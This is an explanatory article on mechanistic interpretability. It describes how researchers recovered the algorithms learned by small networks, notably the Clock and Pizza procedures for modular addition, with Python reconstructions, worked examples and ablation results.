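# Small neural networks whose learned algorithm was recovered as code

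## What counts as recovering a network's algorithm as code

Recovering a neural network's algorithm means writing down, as a short program or a formula, the procedure that a trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights or parameters, start out random. Training adjusts them a little at a time so that the outputs move closer to the right answers on a set of examples. The people who train the network choose the examples and the rule for adjusting the weights, but they don't choose the procedure it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

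*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the research field of mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. This aim is older than the field's name. Barez and colleagues trace it to work in the early 1990s that extracted finite state machines from networks. (A finite state machine is a procedure with a fixed set of states and a table of which state follows which.) Researchers have translated some small networks into understandable algorithms, but nobody can yet do this for a whole large language model.

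### Small networks and exact tasks

The successes come from algorithmic tasks, which have an exact rule. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap round to 0 on reaching 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Correct answers to tasks like these are easy to generate, and a computer can sometimes check every possible input. The networks can also be tiny. Those in *AlgZoo*, a collection of test cases from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One drawback is that researchers usually know a correct algorithm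 beforehand, and it is easy to see in a network what one expects to find.

Most of these networks contain a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Without the zeroing step, the two multiplications would be equivalent to one, and the block could compute only linear functions.

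A recurrent network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector forward, its hidden state h. At step i it computes

h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i),

where x_i is the new item and y_i the output. In the networks of Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, f and g are both small MLPs. Whatever such a network remembers has to sit in h. If it adds two binary numbers digit by digit, for instance, h must somehow hold the carry.

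A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes all positions of a sequence together and keeps a separate vector for each. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the network computes a score for every position it can draw information from, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of those positions' information to the current position's vector. An MLP then transforms each vector separately.

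A network of either type that chooses between answers ends by giving each possible answer a score, called a logit, and its answer is the one with the highest logit. The network that picks the largest of four numbers produces 64 logits, one for each number it could output.

Researchers test whether part of a network matters by ablating it, which means removing it or replacing its output with something uninformative, and checking whether the answers change. Gross and colleagues suspected that their networks' answers did not depend on the order of the four numbers. When they set the part of the attention scores that depends on position to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so the networks did not need that part.

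### Why the weights are not already a readable program

A network's weights are already a program in the literal sense that anyone can run them and reproduce the network's behaviour exactly, but they are not readable.

Many different settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, an RNN can keep a running total in a single hidden number, with the update h ← h + x and the output y = h. If it stores −3 times the total instead, the update becomes h ← h − 3x and the output becomes y = −h/3, but the outputs are the same for every input. With n hidden numbers, many more such changes are possible. If the update is linear, h_i = Wh_{i−1} + Vx_i + b, and the output depends on Uh_i, then for any invertible matrix A one can store Ah in place of h, change W to AWA⁻¹, V to AV, b to Ab and U to UA⁻¹, and leave every output unchanged. If the update passes through an MLP with ReLU, fewer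 changes preserve the function, but one can still renumber the neurons, or scale a neuron up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor. Training starts from random weights, so it ends at an arbitrary one of these equivalent settings. As Michaud and colleagues point out, this is why even the smallest network that solves a task tends to have weights that look random.

Arbitrary changes of coordinates can make extracted code hard to read. One Python program, extracted from an RNN trained to output the sum of the last five numbers, has five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and update lines such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. The program works, and after a tidying stage undoes the coordinate changes, it stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

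The other reason is that a network's values are continuous. In a program the carry is 0 or 1, but in a network it is a region in a space of real numbers, and the activations (the values that pass through the network on a given input) scatter inside it. Whoever writes the code has to decide which differences between activations matter and which are noise. Michaud and colleagues, for example, round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number, then look for hidden states that form clusters or a regular grid. This step fails when the network computes with the values in between.

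An exact translation can also be too long to read. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) proved in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that a certain kind of transformer can be translated exactly into a dialect of RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The proof requires the network's normalisation steps to behave like linear ones. The translation is 16,201,616 lines long for a four-layer transformer trained to find the most frequent character in a string, and 56 lines long for a one-layer transformer trained on the same task. When the researchers removed the parts that made little difference to the answers, both translations shrank to equivalent three-line programs that count how often each character appears and give the highest score to the most common one.

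### The look-up table objection

If code only had to behave like the network, a complete look-up table of the network's answers would be enough. It would match the network on every input, including those the network gets wrong. The table would have 12,769 rows for addition modulo 113 and 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, for finding the largest of four numbers.

A lookup table of a network's inputs and outputs is a program, but it hardly explains the network. It is as long as a full record of the behaviour it is meant to explain, gives no output for inputs outside the table, and contains no testable claim about the network's internals.

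The objection to a table depends on how long it is relative to the range of behaviour it covers. A procedure for the network that adds binary numbers digit by digit fits in a table with one row for each combination of the carry and the two incoming digits. These eight rows cover numbers of any length, while a table of inputs and outputs for ten-digit numbers alone needs over a million. The eight rows define a finite state machine, and most people would accept them as an account of how to add. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) makes a related point about formal proofs, treating accuracy and simplicity as separate virtues of an explanation. A complete table of inputs and outputs has only accuracy. In MIPS, the pipeline of Michaud and colleagues, tables are an intermediate step. Once the hidden states are discrete, a search looks for the simplest formula that reproduces each table.

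### Four grades of recovery

Researchers use "reverse-engineered" for results that commit them to very different amounts. It helps to sort the results into four grades.

The weakest account of a network's algorithm is a verbal description. For example, the networks that pick the largest of four numbers can be described as attending mostly to the larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. This tells a reader a lot, but it contains no quantities, so it can't be used to predict which inputs the networks will get wrong. A vague enough description is also consistent with almost any test result.

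A formula that predicts the internal activations is easier to refute. Nanda and colleagues found that sums of cosines at five frequencies account for 95% of the variation in the logits of their modular-addition network, and that related formulas fit the activations of its MLP. Anyone can measure the error of such a formula, or replace the network's own values with the formula's and check whether the answers change. The formula also makes clear that 5% of the variation in the logits is unexplained, which a verbal description would have hidden.

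The next grade is an executable program that can replace the network. Every step must be explicit, including the routine ones at the start and end of a sequence. Huang and colleagues contrast programs with circuits, the sub-networks that much interpretability research looks for. A circuit usually applies to one input length and one template, whereas a program with the right operations runs on sequences of any length. Their programs and those from MIPS are of this grade.

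The most demanding grade requires a proof or numerical estimate of the network's accuracy, derived from the explanation. Gross and colleagues wrote procedures that take a network's weights and return an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The crudest runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy, which averages 0.9992 over 151 trained networks, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and uses no understanding of how the network works. A proof that uses the separation between attending and copying needs about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 0.953. Proofs that use more of the explanation need as few as about 2²¹ operations, but the best of these guarantees only 0.70.

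The guarantee weakens because a proof must allow for the worst values the unexplained part of the network could take, whereas an ordinary ablation replaces that part with zero or an average. Small unexplained remainders in several components can add up to a large worst case even when they do no harm in practice. A weak bound therefore indicates how much of the network's good performance depends on something nobody has described, and it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

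ARC asks for an estimate of a network's accuracy, rather than the proof that Gross and colleagues ask for. ARC holds that explaining why a network performs well means deducing its accuracy from the structure of the weights, without trying out sample inputs. A good estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computing. ARC also has a stricter test, surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of the network's success remains a coincidence. ARC's researchers worked out what several neurons do in a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. They still count the network as unexplained because that knowledge has not produced an adequate estimate of its accuracy.

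The grades are not strictly ordered. Brute force yields a perfect accuracy figure but no explanation. A proof about a recovered program also may not apply to the network. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a language for machine-checked proofs, to show that their extracted adder is correct for binary numbers of any length, but this does not prove that the RNN it came from would also add numbers of any length.

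### Solving the task and matching the network

Match accuracy measures how closely a recovered program reproduces the network's behavior. It is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer, right or wrong. It is easy to confuse with task accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program gives the correct answer, regardless of what the network answers.

Task accuracy and match accuracy are the same when the network makes no mistakes. Michaud and colleagues used task accuracy, counting a task as solved if the Python program got everything right. Since they kept only tasks on which an RNN had reached 100% on its test data, a perfect program also agrees with the network on that data. The two measures can differ when the network makes mistakes. ARC's 432-parameter trained network is right 95.3% of the time, and a different network that ARC built by hand is right 99% of the time.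 The handmade network must therefore be right on at least 3.7% of inputs where the trained one is wrong, so its match accuracy with the trained network is at most 96.3%.

Huang and colleagues measure match accuracy and call a program faithful if it reaches 90%. The measure is strict in that the program has to agree with the network at every scored position of a sequence, and one deviation makes the whole sequence a miss. It is also lenient, because a program that always gives the correct answer has a match accuracy equal to the network's own task accuracy. If the network is right 97% of the time, a textbook solution written by someone who has never looked at the network will match it 97% of the time and pass. Their main protection against this is that they obtain their programs by translating the network's weights and then pruning.

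Even perfect scores on both tests leave the procedure open. Suppose a network returns the larger of two whole numbers and never errs. Each of these lines reproduces it:

```
return max(a, b)
return (a + b + abs(a - b)) // 2
```

Two programs that return the larger of two numbers, a and b, can both score 100% on task accuracy and match accuracy. One compares the numbers and returns the larger, while the other adds their sum to their absolute difference and halves the result. To tell which one the network uses, researchers have to look inside it for a quantity such as a + b and check whether the answer depends on it.

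Examining a network's internals may not identify a single algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small MLP on XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and then searched exhaustively for explanations. In one test, called an interchange, they ran the network on one input, replaced the values of the neurons that supposedly hold an intermediate result with their values from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the candidate algorithm predicted. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, each at several places in the same network. Many different sub-networks also reproduced the full network's answers without error. XOR has only four possible inputs, which limits how well such tests can distinguish between candidates, and a richer task may well rule out more of them. Still,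 a "recovered program" is best understood as a procedure that has passed certain stated tests, which other procedures might also pass.

The network's origin also matters. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns hand-written RASP programs into transformer weights. Recovering a program from a compiled network shows that a method can find what a programmer put there, but it isn't evidence about the algorithms that training produces. Even a little training can move a network away from its source code. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions by training a single matrix, with a penalty for departing from the original's activations. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be full agreement. Apparently, this was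 because it stored each item's destination as one number instead of using a separate slot for every possible position.

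## Modular addition by rotations at a few frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained their modular-addition network only on examples and found a trigonometric procedure in its weights. A person adding 100 and 50 modulo 113 gets 150 and subtracts 113. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and gives the highest score to the answer at the resulting angle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Clock algorithm because people do the same with a clock when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

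### The network and its five frequencies

The network is a one-layer transformer. Its input has three positions, which hold a, b and an equals sign, and it gives its answer at the equals sign. Each position carries a vector of 128 numbers. Four attention heads, which run in parallel with their own weights, move information from a and b to the equals sign. An MLP with 512 neurons then processes the result, and a final matrix turns it into 113 logits. The network has about 226,000 parameters in total.

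The researchers trained the network for 40,000 steps, using all of the training examples (about 3,830, or 30% of the pairs) at each step. They applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. After around 10,000 steps, the network's accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

The number n sits on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step of one goes. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once, in order, and with k = 14 they go round 14 times before returning to the start. Frequencies k and 113 − k give mirror-image arrangements, which leaves 56 different frequencies.

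The network learned to use five of these frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nothing in the task distinguishes them from the others. Four more networks, trained the same way from different random weights, each learned to use a different set of three or four. For networks consisting only of an MLP, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the initial random weights.

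### From two angles to an answer

At each frequency the algorithm has three steps.

1. The embedding, a table that assigns a vector to each number, converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Attention and the MLP multiply these values together and combine the products according to two standard identities:
   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
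3. The output weights score every candidate answer c with a third identity:
   - cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on the input, so the network can store them as weights, and the third step only has to multiply by constants and add. The network then adds up each candidate's scores over the five frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only when a + b and c are equal modulo 113. Going round the circle has the same effect as subtracting 113, so no step does the subtraction.

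Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, describe the same computation with matrices. Each number becomes a 2×2 matrix that rotates the plane by that number's angle. The product of the matrices for a and b is the matrix for a + b. Multiplying it by the matrix that rotates back by c's angle leaves a rotation by w(a+b−c), and the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix add up to 2cos(w(a+b−c)). In this description, each frequency gives a complete procedure for addition, and the network runs five of them in parallel.

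The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand for 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1. Each step of one is then 360/7 = 51.4 degrees. The number 3 becomes cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and the number 5 becomes cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The identities in step 2 give

cos(w(3+5)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623

sin(w(3+5)) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.782

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the angle of the number 1. Step 3 then gives the seven candidates these scores:

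| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.623 | 1.000 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 | −0.223 |

The answer is 1, and it beats its neighbours 0 and 2 by 0.377.

### Why one frequency is not enough

With 113 numbers on the circle, the points are much closer together. At k = 1, the right answer's neighbours are 3.2 degrees away and score cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, so the gap shrinks to 0.0015.

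Using another frequency only changes which wrong answers score close to the right one. At k = 14, the immediate neighbours of the right answer score only 0.71, but a candidate off by 8 lies 8 × 14 = 112 points round the circle, one short of a full turn, and scores 0.9985. Since 113 is prime, every frequency places the numbers on the same 113 points in a different order, so the gap between the right answer's score and the next highest is always 0.0015.

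Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Local Interaction Basis* that one frequency would be enough in principle, because the right answer still has the highest score. But training converts the logits into probabilities and minimises the loss, which is −ln p when the network gives the right answer probability p. To reach the finished network's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ with one frequency, the network would have to multiply the cosine by about 10,000, which weight decay discourages. A small error elsewhere in the network could also change which of two candidates scores higher when their scores are only 0.0015 apart.

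Adding frequencies solves this because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency scores much lower at another. An answer off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.962 at those frequencies but −0.651 at frequency 52. If all five frequencies are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, those off by 16, score 2.59. The gap is then 2.41, more than 1,500 times as large as with one frequency, and multiplying the cosines by about 7 is enough to reach the same loss.

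### The algorithm in Python

```python
from math import cos, sin, pi

P = 113
FREQUENCIES = (14, 35, 41, 42, 52)

def add_mod(a, b):
    scores = [0.0] * P
    for k in FREQUENCIES:
        w = 2 * pi * k / P
        # embedding
        cos_a, sin_a = cos(w * a), sin(w * a)
        cos_b, sin_b = cos(w * b), sin(w * b)
        # attention and MLP
        cos_sum = cos_a * cos_b - sin_a * sin_b
        sin_sum = sin_a * cos_b + cos_a * sin_b
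        # output weights
        for c in range(P):
            scores[c] += cos_sum * cos(w * c) + sin_sum * sin(w * c)
    return scores.index(max(scores))
```

This version weights every frequency equally, while the formula that Nanda and colleagues fitted to the logits has a separate coefficient for each. The function returns the right sum for all 12,769 pairs, because the right candidate always scores 5 and no other scores above 2.59. The network is also right on nearly all pairs, so the match accuracy between the two is close to 100%. But `(a + b) % 113` would match the network just as well, so evidence that the network uses trigonometry has to come from its internals.

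### What the weights and activations contain

Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a constant plus cosines and sines at 56 frequencies, and a Fourier transform computes how much of each the list contains. A list without a regular pattern contains some of every frequency. When Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to the embedding, they found appreciable amounts of only six frequencies, five of which the later parts of the network use. The logits depend on both a and b, so they have 12,769 possible components. Only 20 are large, and these are products of a cosine or sine of a with a cosine or sine of b, four for each of the five frequencies.

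The network works with waves at a few frequencies, and the matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 logits gives further evidence of what it does with them. According to the algorithm, this matrix should contain ten patterns, cos(wc) and sin(wc) at each of the five frequencies, and each pattern should multiply a weighted sum of neurons. A matrix built from only these ten patterns differs from the original by less than 0.55% of the original's size.

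The weighted sums of neurons should in turn equal cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), up to a constant. At frequency 14, the two largest terms in the sum that feeds the cosine pattern are

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb).

This is almost exactly 44.1 times the expansion of cos(w(a+b)). The algorithm predicts the two products, the minus sign and the near-equal coefficients, and it is hard to see how a network that added differently would produce all of them. A single cos(w(a+b)) term accounts for 93.2% of the variation in this sum. Across all ten sums, the figure ranges from 93.2% to 98.2%.

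Individual neurons fit less closely. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the cosines and sines of one frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The neurons also divide by frequency in how they affect the output. For example, the 44 neurons that belong to frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through cos(wc) and sin(wc) at that frequency.

Attention does some of the multiplying. At the equals sign, each head gives a weight A to the first number and practically all the rest, 1 − A, to the second. In every head, A is close to ½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) at a single frequency, plus a smaller sine term. This formula accounts for 98% to 99% of the variation in A. If v(n) is the information that the head copies from a number n, then the head's output is Av(a) + (1 − A)v(b). Leaving out the sine term, this equals

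½(v(a) + v(b)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(v(a) − v(b)).

If v(n) contains sin(wn), multiplying out the brackets gives some terms that involve only a or only b, plus −α(cos(wa)sin(wb) + sin(wa)cos(wb)), which equals −α sin(w(a+b)). The head produces this wave in a + b because its attention weight and the information it copies both depend on the inputs.

Two of the four heads work this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns at frequency 42 and copy nearly the same information, so their products cancel and together they only strengthen the waves for a and b. The products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore arise in the MLP.

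### Removing the frequencies

A good fit could still describe something the network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues also replaced and removed parts of the network. For comparison, a network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of ln 113 ≈ 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their quadratic formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
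| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons' activations | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten output patterns | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten output patterns | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Without the ten patterns, the network did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did not. The four networks with other random starting weights gave the same result. Their losses rose from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11 without their own key frequencies, and fell to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ with only those frequencies left.

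Later work found similar results in different networks. Zhong and colleagues trained a standard one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, and its accuracy stayed at 100% when they reduced its embedding to the three main circles. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports tests at modulus 31 that kept or removed particular frequencies, with randomly drawn frequencies for comparison, and these networks also relied on a small set of frequencies.

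Most of the replacements in the table lower the loss, so the parts they discard were making the network's predictions slightly worse. This is good evidence that the formula contains what the network needs for the task. It is weaker evidence that the formula reproduces the network, because the loss compares the logits with the right answers, not with the network's original logits. A formula can achieve a lower loss than the network by omitting the network's imperfections, which a full account would also describe.

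### The same frequencies during training

In grokking, a network soon gets its training examples right but fails on new ones, then much later, and rather suddenly, gets the new ones right too. Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to detect the rotation algorithm thousands of steps before this jump in test accuracy.

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" defines two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the ordinary results stay flat. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies used by the finished network are kept in the logits, so it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those five frequencies removed. Removing them should greatly increase the loss of a network that relies on rotations, but hardly affect one that has memorised its training pairs, because memorised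 answers have no regular pattern and spread over all frequencies.

For the first 1,400 steps, excluded loss fell together with training loss, as expected from memorisation. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network shifted from memorised answers to rotations. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, test loss suddenly dropped and the total size of the weights fell sharply. The researchers conclude that weight decay was removing the memorised answers, which had been interfering with a rotation algorithm already in place. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks never showed the sudden drop in test loss.

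These measurements provide evidence for the formula that the finished network cannot, because the researchers could use the five frequencies they read off at the end of training to give an orderly account of the thousands of steps before it. The other four networks went through the same phases. All five networks finished memorising at around step 1,400 but reached the later phases at different times.

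*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) argues that training sharpens an algorithm that is present from early on. MLPs learned modular addition from training data with so many wrong labels that they reached an accuracy of only 0.40%. Idealised networks, built from the angles found in the MLPs' weights, reached 95.8%. This is striking evidence of hidden structure, but it also shows that an idealised network can behave very differently from the original. If both figures cover the same inputs, the two can agree on at most 4.6% of them, because they can both be right on at most 0.40% and both be wrong on at most 4.2%.

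### How much of the network the formula covers

Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes modular addition in those terms. The description is fair for the addition procedure, but less so for the network. In a later comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the blog post that preceded the paper, Nanda writes more cautiously that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand".

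To find the formula, people had to guess what kind to look for. According to *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), the work required a hypothesis about the mechanism, probes designed to test it, and manual checks. A wrong guess can hide a simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* gives the example of networks that multiply modulo a prime. They seem to use all frequencies under the ordinary Fourier transform, but they use only a few under a transform suited to multiplication.

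Automation has had mixed success. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* extracts rotations automatically from two-layer transformers that add modulo 53. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to group a network's internal features by frequency without telling their method what to look for. The method mostly worked on the network they had picked as the simplest of five, but was unreliable on the rest. MIPS failed on recurrent networks that add modulo 4 to 8.

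The formula also fits some networks much better than others. Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks with other training sets, depths and moduli, and found some version of the algorithm in every network that had trained with weight decay and generalised. In these networks, the formula accounted for between 63.9% and 99.0% of the variation in the logits, compared with 95% in the main network. The network with the lowest share had seen 80% of all pairs in training and used only frequencies 38 and 41, but was still more than 99.95% accurate.

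The analysis also omits a direct path that carries the vector at the equals sign past the MLP to the output. The researchers ignored this path because removing it did not change the network's accuracy, although doing so nearly quadrupled the loss from a very low level.

The largest gap is in the MLP. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that the original analysis describes the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes one from the other. An MLP has no step that multiplies two of its inputs together, yet at three of the five frequencies it has to supply the products. Nanda and colleagues established that it does so by fitting formulas to its activations on all 12,769 possible input pairs. This is practical for that many pairs, but it doesn't give a derivation from the weights. Yip and colleagues found such a derivation, in which the MLP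 approximates an integral, but only for networks with constant attention. Those networks use a variant of the algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. For the network that adds modulo 113, the two lines of the Python function that compute `cos_sum` and `sin_sum` give the MLP's output, but not how its neurons produce it.

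## Different algorithms for modular addition and disputed accounts of group networks

A small change to a network can change the algorithm it learns. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. In some of these networks, they fixed the attention so that a and b always got equal weight. These networks still learned to add, but they could not use attention to multiply the waves for a and b, as the Clock algorithm does. Their MLPs received little more than the sum of the two numbers' vectors. The researchers call the algorithm these networks learned "Pizza".

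### The Pizza algorithm

The Pizza's embedding places each number n on a circle at the angle wn, as the Clock's does. The Pizza then works on points inside the circle.

1. Attention averages the points for a and b, which gives the midpoint between them.
2. The MLP doubles the midpoint's angle. That angle is either w(a+b)/2 or the same plus half a turn, and doubling gives w(a+b) in both cases, because two half turns make a full one.
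3. The output weights score each candidate c by how closely its angle wc matches the doubled angle.

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The answers therefore divide the disc into slices, two opposite ones for each answer, which is where the name comes from.

Doubling an angle sounds as if it needs multiplication, but absolute values are enough, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t. An MLP can easily compute an absolute value from two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU is the step that sets negative numbers to zero. The simplest version that Zhong and colleagues give looks like this for one frequency:

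```python
from math import cos, sin, sqrt

def pizza_waves(a, b, w):
    # midpoint of the two points on the circle
    x = (cos(w * a) + cos(w * b)) / 2
    y = (sin(w * a) + sin(w * b)) / 2
    # double its angle using absolute values
    cos_sum = abs(x) - abs(y)
    sin_sum = (abs(x + y) - abs(x - y)) / sqrt(2)
    return cos_sum, sin_sum
```

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, the midpoint is (−0.562, −0.271). The function returns (0.291, 0.383), a vector at 52.7 degrees. This is closest to the angle for 1, which is 51.4 degrees, so the answer is correct even though the doubling is only approximate. The trained networks use a more complicated combination of absolute values.

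With exact doubling, the score of a candidate c at one frequency is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor alone is the Clock's score. The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is the Pizza algorithm's weakness. If a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the centre and every candidate answer scores close to zero. At modulus 59, the first factor drops to 0.027 for the worst pairs. Using several frequencies helps because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A Pizza network with its embedding reduced to a single circle was right on 32.8% of pairs, and with three circles it was right on more than 90%.

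### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

Because of the extra factor, the logits alone are enough to distinguish the two algorithms. The right answer's logit should depend on the difference a − b in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues measure this with a quantity called distance irrelevance. They take the standard deviation of the right answer's logit among pairs (a, b) with the same difference, average it over all differences, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value of 0 means that the difference completely determines the logit. Their example network with constant attention scored 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

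Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in a's vector and in b's vector. The responses generally differ in the Clock, which multiplies the two vectors together, but are the same in the Pizza, which adds them first. The network with constant attention scored 99.37% and the one with ordinary attention scored 33.36%. This measure is better at ruling out the Clock than at establishing the Pizza, since constant attention makes the responses nearly equal whatever the MLP does next. The researchers treat distance irrelevance as the deciding evidence for the Pizza.

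To find out what makes a network learn the Clock or the Pizza, they introduced an attention rate, which blends constant attention (rate 0) with ordinary attention (rate 1). Low rates produced the Pizza and high rates the Clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. Wider networks switched to the Clock only at higher rates. Their explanation is that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does little for attention, whose weights remain single numbers. Networks near the boundary may run the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others.

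This applies only to networks whose embeddings form circles. By the researchers' strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the paper does not explain their algorithms. Most of the deeper networks in these experiments may therefore use procedures other than the Clock and the Pizza, the two that people have understood.

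### The MLP as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and found that it doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues worked out from the weights how it does so, which the original analysis of the Clock network had left unexplained.

They studied networks with constant attention and 512 neurons, again at modulus 59. Nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency. Its input is a wave in a + b, shifted by an angle φ that differs from neuron to neuron:

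cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ).

The neuron sets negative values to zero and sends the result to each candidate c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The shift in the output weight is almost exactly twice the shift in the input, and the shifts are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Leaving aside the factor in a − b, adding up the neurons then approximates an integral with a known value:

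∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs over a full turn. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in a school exercise on estimating areas. The integral gives the right wave because cutting off the negative half of a wave creates new waves at multiples of its frequency. The doubled shifts in the output weights make all of these cancel except the one at twice the frequency.

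The rectangles come close to the true area. In the main network, which uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, the error was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. The researchers also proved upper limits on the error without running through the inputs, but these were much weaker, from 48% to 70%. The proof assumes that the errors of all the rectangles add up, but a gap partly cancels an overlap next to it. Nobody has found an efficient way to account for that cancellation.

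The explanation holds for most of the trained networks. In 100 of the 151, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. Within those 100, the integration error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies, counting each network's frequencies separately.

### When the wrong formula fits better

The main network that Yip and colleagues studied has constant attention, and its MLP performs the Pizza's angle doubling. But when they fitted both formulas to its logits, the Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation and the Pizza formula for only 86%, so the logits alone would have suggested the wrong algorithm.

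The cause is a second, weaker wave in each neuron, usually at twice the neuron's main frequency. It adds a term to the logits proportional to

−cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)).

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so this term favours the right answer just where the Pizza's own score vanishes. If it is half as strong as the main term, for example, the combined factor multiplying cos(w(a+b−c)) varies only between 0.5 and 0.75, while the Pizza's factor varies between 0 and 1. The logits then depend much less on a − b and look like a Clock's. To check this, the researchers split ReLU into a linear part and an absolute-value part and examined the absolute-value part's contribution to the logits. The Pizza formula fits 99% of the variation in that contribution, and the Clock formula fits 85%.

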